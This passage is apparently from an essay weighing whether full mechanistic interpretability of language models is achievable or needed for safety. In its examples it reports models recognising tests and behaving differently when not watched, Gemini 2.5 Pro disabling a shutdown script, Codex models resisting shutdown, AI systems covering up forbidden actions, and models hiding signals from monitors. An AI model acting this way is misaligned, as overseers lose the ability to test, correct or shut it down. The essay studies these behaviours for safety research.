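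The absence of a word from the lens's readout is much weaker evidence than its presence. The lens misses concepts that need more than one token, is unreliable in the early layers, and in the adjective test failed to show information the model was using. Tools that describe activations in whole sentences avoid the single-token limit, but they can also leave things out, and omissions are harder to notice in a fluent paragraph. Finding no sign of deception in a million tokens of readouts is informative only if the same tool has reliably found deception in models known to have it, on tasks of similar length.

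## Expert judgement: whether complete understanding is reachable or needed

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete understanding of a network. Some think full reverse engineering is possible, given better units of analysis and enough automation. Others want partial understanding that solves particular safety problems. A tool that reliably finds deception in test models, for example, could be useful long before anyone understands the rest of the network. Still others think explaining a network piece by piece is a mistake and would rather describe it at a higher level.

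### The case for complete understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the best-known optimistic view. He wants a check-up for AI models, similar to an MRI scan, that would probably catch a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers could treat a problem through training and then scan the model again. Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, mainly because researchers could now identify millions of concepts in a model and trace its reasoning, which they could not do a year earlier.

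He also acknowledged that much remained to be found. Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the team had found at most 3%. He expected models to contain millions of circuits. Researchers had found a small number by hand, so the search would have to be automated.

Amodei's scan would still fall short of complete understanding. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems", which may not require complete understanding, just as a doctor can detect most tumours without a full theory of the body.

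Cammarata, at Goodfire, suggests that the field made its task harder than necessary. If most neurons have one main function, researchers can study the network directly, without first training a second model to untangle it. They could then use AI agents to run very large numbers of experiments on its neurons and circuits. He says his retrained image network is the first non-trivial one he feels he mostly understands.

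Automation would help find mechanisms, but someone would still have to check the results. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Agents that explained millions of circuits would create the same problem on a much larger scale.

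Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, personally defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, so the programmer can be misled for a long time. A proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from today's.

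Gao thinks the field can measure its progress. The 2022 circuit for the indirect-object task used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable, while the earlier team explained an existing one. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. He hopes the next big step will be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He accepts that full understanding might turn out to be impossible, but argues for pursuing it because it would be so valuable.

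### The case for partial understanding

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped treating complete reverse engineering as its main goal. They wrote that this did mean giving up "in a strictly technical sense".

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers recorded its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference from the model's activations and ran the tests again, and the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This method didn't require knowing how the model recognised a test. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work, did no better.

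The DeepMind team points out a possible flaw in this result. If the subtracted direction also contained concepts related to bad behaviour, the intervention could have caused some of what it seemed to reveal. The team doubts that this happened here, but considers it important to check.

In another case the team didn't need the model's internals. During a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation for Gemini didn't cover those models.

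Google DeepMind gives several reasons for abandoning the larger goal. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Agents that use tools over many steps are far more complicated than a single forward pass. Models designed to be readable are still too expensive to build at the size of leading models.

The team's own experience also mattered. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of 2024, while the team was trying to improve how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations. The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders' features. The features were useful for finding explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

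The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are objective tests that stand in for an aim nobody can test yet. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. But a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss better-hidden deception.

Some readers objected that this approach would discourage important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. The DeepMind team replied that this might be right, and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. The team claims only that the next researcher to join would probably do more good on a practical problem, not that nobody should attempt complete understanding.

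A commenter on Gao's essay also worries that developers who train a model against a signal from its internals may teach it to hide the signal, so practical tools could stop working just as people come to depend on them. The commenter thinks deeper understanding might hold up better, because developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of training against its symptom. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet understood a large model deeply enough to test it.

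### The case for higher-level descriptions

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability starts at the wrong level. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what each neuron contributes. A neural network is also a complex system, in which very many weak connections together produce behaviour that no part has alone.

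They also argue that a leading model is too large to explain in one paragraph. Its weights take up terabytes, and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that much compression were possible, they suggest, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation also tends to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

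Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott look at the record of interpretability research and conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset but a different meaning on another. A DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, and their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

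An older essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, reaches a similar view for a different reason. It argues that an advanced AI acting in the world may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to predict what it will do than to run it. It also argues that a coarser model of the AI has a better chance of making predictions that hold in new situations.

The argument from compression is convincing against explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but few people want to do that. Biologists don't expect to fit the human body into a paragraph, and they can still explain how the kidney works. Similarly, the theorem about completely faithful explanations doesn't rule out partial ones.

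The argument about unusual cases also applies to the proposed alternative, because a direction for honesty compresses the model even more than a circuit does and so should lose at least as many exceptions. Higher-level descriptions work for the weather because most molecular detail averages out. The detail doesn't average out in a network that behaves normally until it sees one particular phrase, and safety researchers worry about such cases.

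The philosophers Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that dividing an AI system into parts and explaining each one fails to show how the whole works. But they recommend more mechanistic research, using the coordinated strategies that biologists use to work out how a system is organised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If they are right, searching for these explanations isn't misguided in principle, though it could still take too long.

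### Anthropic changes its priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly followed a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction, which brings it somewhat closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted.

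Lindsey's first reason is that present-day safety work needs interpretability. Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to investigate why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

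This reason would hold even if full reverse engineering were certain to succeed in ten years, so the announcement is better evidence of urgency than of impossibility. It also suggests that the team doesn't expect complete understanding within 18 months, since a project that close to success would have met the new standard. The DeepMind announcement is stronger evidence of difficulty, because that team said it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own.

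Two leading teams changed course within about a year, but they influence each other, so their shifts are not fully independent evidence. DeepMind's main example was work by Lindsey's team, and Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post. He and Nanda also commented on Gao's defence of the opposite view. The field is small enough that a few conversations could account for much of the agreement.

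### How much understanding safety needs

Part of the disagreement is about what people want to do with an explanation, because different uses require very different amounts of understanding. Lindsey wants to understand bad behaviour after it happens, catch it as it happens, and anticipate how training will affect it. Nanda describes an older hope of reverse engineering a model so thoroughly that people could be sure it contained no deception.

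| Task | What researchers would have to understand |
|---|---|
| Explain one harmful action | What caused that action, well enough to rule out the main alternatives |
| Catch a known kind of misbehaviour | A signal that goes with it, and how often the signal is wrong |
| Predict the effects of training | Which mechanisms a given kind of training strengthens or creates |
| Guarantee that a model will never deceive | Every mechanism that could lead to deception, on any input |

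Only a robust guarantee about a model clearly needs something close to complete understanding. In an interview quoted in *interview neel nanda on the race to read ai minds*, Nanda says he now sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give one. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

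A comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* considers three standards for full understanding. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because a person can't hold that much detail. Giving the person unlimited time for each question doesn't solve this, the commenter argues, because they would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong, which would again require all the detail. If the answer only has to be more reliable than one from simpler methods, the goal might be attainable, but the commenter doesn't see why anyone would still call it ambitious.

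An account of a model could predict its behaviour on nearly all new inputs, or on all inputs of a certain kind, without being complete. An engineer might accept an account like that for a bridge. But if the model could be deliberately hiding something, the few inputs the account doesn't cover could be the ones that matter.

### What slow progress shows

Ten years of work toward this goal have produced disappointing results, but Google DeepMind says it "can't rule out" that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment.

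Slow progress should still make people less confident. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that complete understanding is reachable, and that if it is, there was a 60% chance of a decisive breakthrough by now. Without a breakthrough, the estimate should fall to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

That is a large drop, but the result is still far from zero. It also depends on the 60%, which is hard to justify. If researchers were using the wrong units for several years, as Cammarata believes, then a breakthrough was unlikely in that period even if the goal was reachable, so the lack of one is weaker evidence that the goal is unreachable. Amodei's optimistic forecast calls for similar caution, because it relied on rapid progress in finding features and circuits, which might be weak evidence of how quickly researchers can put them together.

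More human or AI labour would speed up labelling neurons and running interventions, but it would help much less where several explanations fit every result.

### Readable parts and useful tools

Cammarata's findings make complete understanding more likely than it would be if neurons were hopelessly mixed, but they are far from showing that a whole model can be understood. Even Gao, whose team isolated some of the cleanest circuits in the field, says that randomly chosen neurons and connections in his sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than the ones in those circuits.

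The DeepMind team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics that also affect performance. Researchers have mostly succeeded with the legible structure and made little progress on the rest. If so, past successes are a biased guide to how hard the remaining work will be.

Useful tools can lead to a similar mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written descriptions of activations to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with these descriptions were better at investigating deliberately misaligned models, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the models misaligned. This addresses a weakness in an earlier exercise, where investigators could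 partly solve the problem by searching a dataset that included the suspicious training documents. But the faults in the benchmark models were planted, so a high success rate at finding them doesn't show how many natural faults the tool would miss.

Shone and Dunlap give a good example of why examining a model's internals is worthwhile even when it offers no guarantee. They studied models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped to show how. Someone who only asked these models questions might have thought the knowledge was gone. Partial understanding can therefore disprove an assurance about a model, which is easier than proving one.

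### How far to trust the experts

Researchers who study model internals know better than anyone which methods failed and how much work a successful explanation took. Their descriptions of particular obstacles and their decisions about how to spend their own time deserve a lot of weight. Their forecasts deserve less, because no one has fully understood a large language model before and so no one has a track record of predicting how long it takes.

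Many of them also have something to gain. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", particularly in industries where customers will pay for explanations. Goodfire's business is interpretability, so it benefits if people think networks are readable. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Claiming that models are nearly understandable could also make it easier to justify building stronger ones.

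Sceptics have interests too. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, the approach he recommends instead. Nanda's team works for Google, which might prefer research with quick practical benefits, though the team says it has a lot of autonomy and denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to the company.

This makes some statements more informative than others, though it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Nanda helped found the field and had good reason to keep defending its original goal, so his doubts count for more than the same doubts from a long-standing critic. Cammarata's change of mind is also informative, because he now rejects evidence he helped publish. In his case, outsiders don't have to rely on his judgement or Goodfire's, because they can examine the neurons, at least in the open models.
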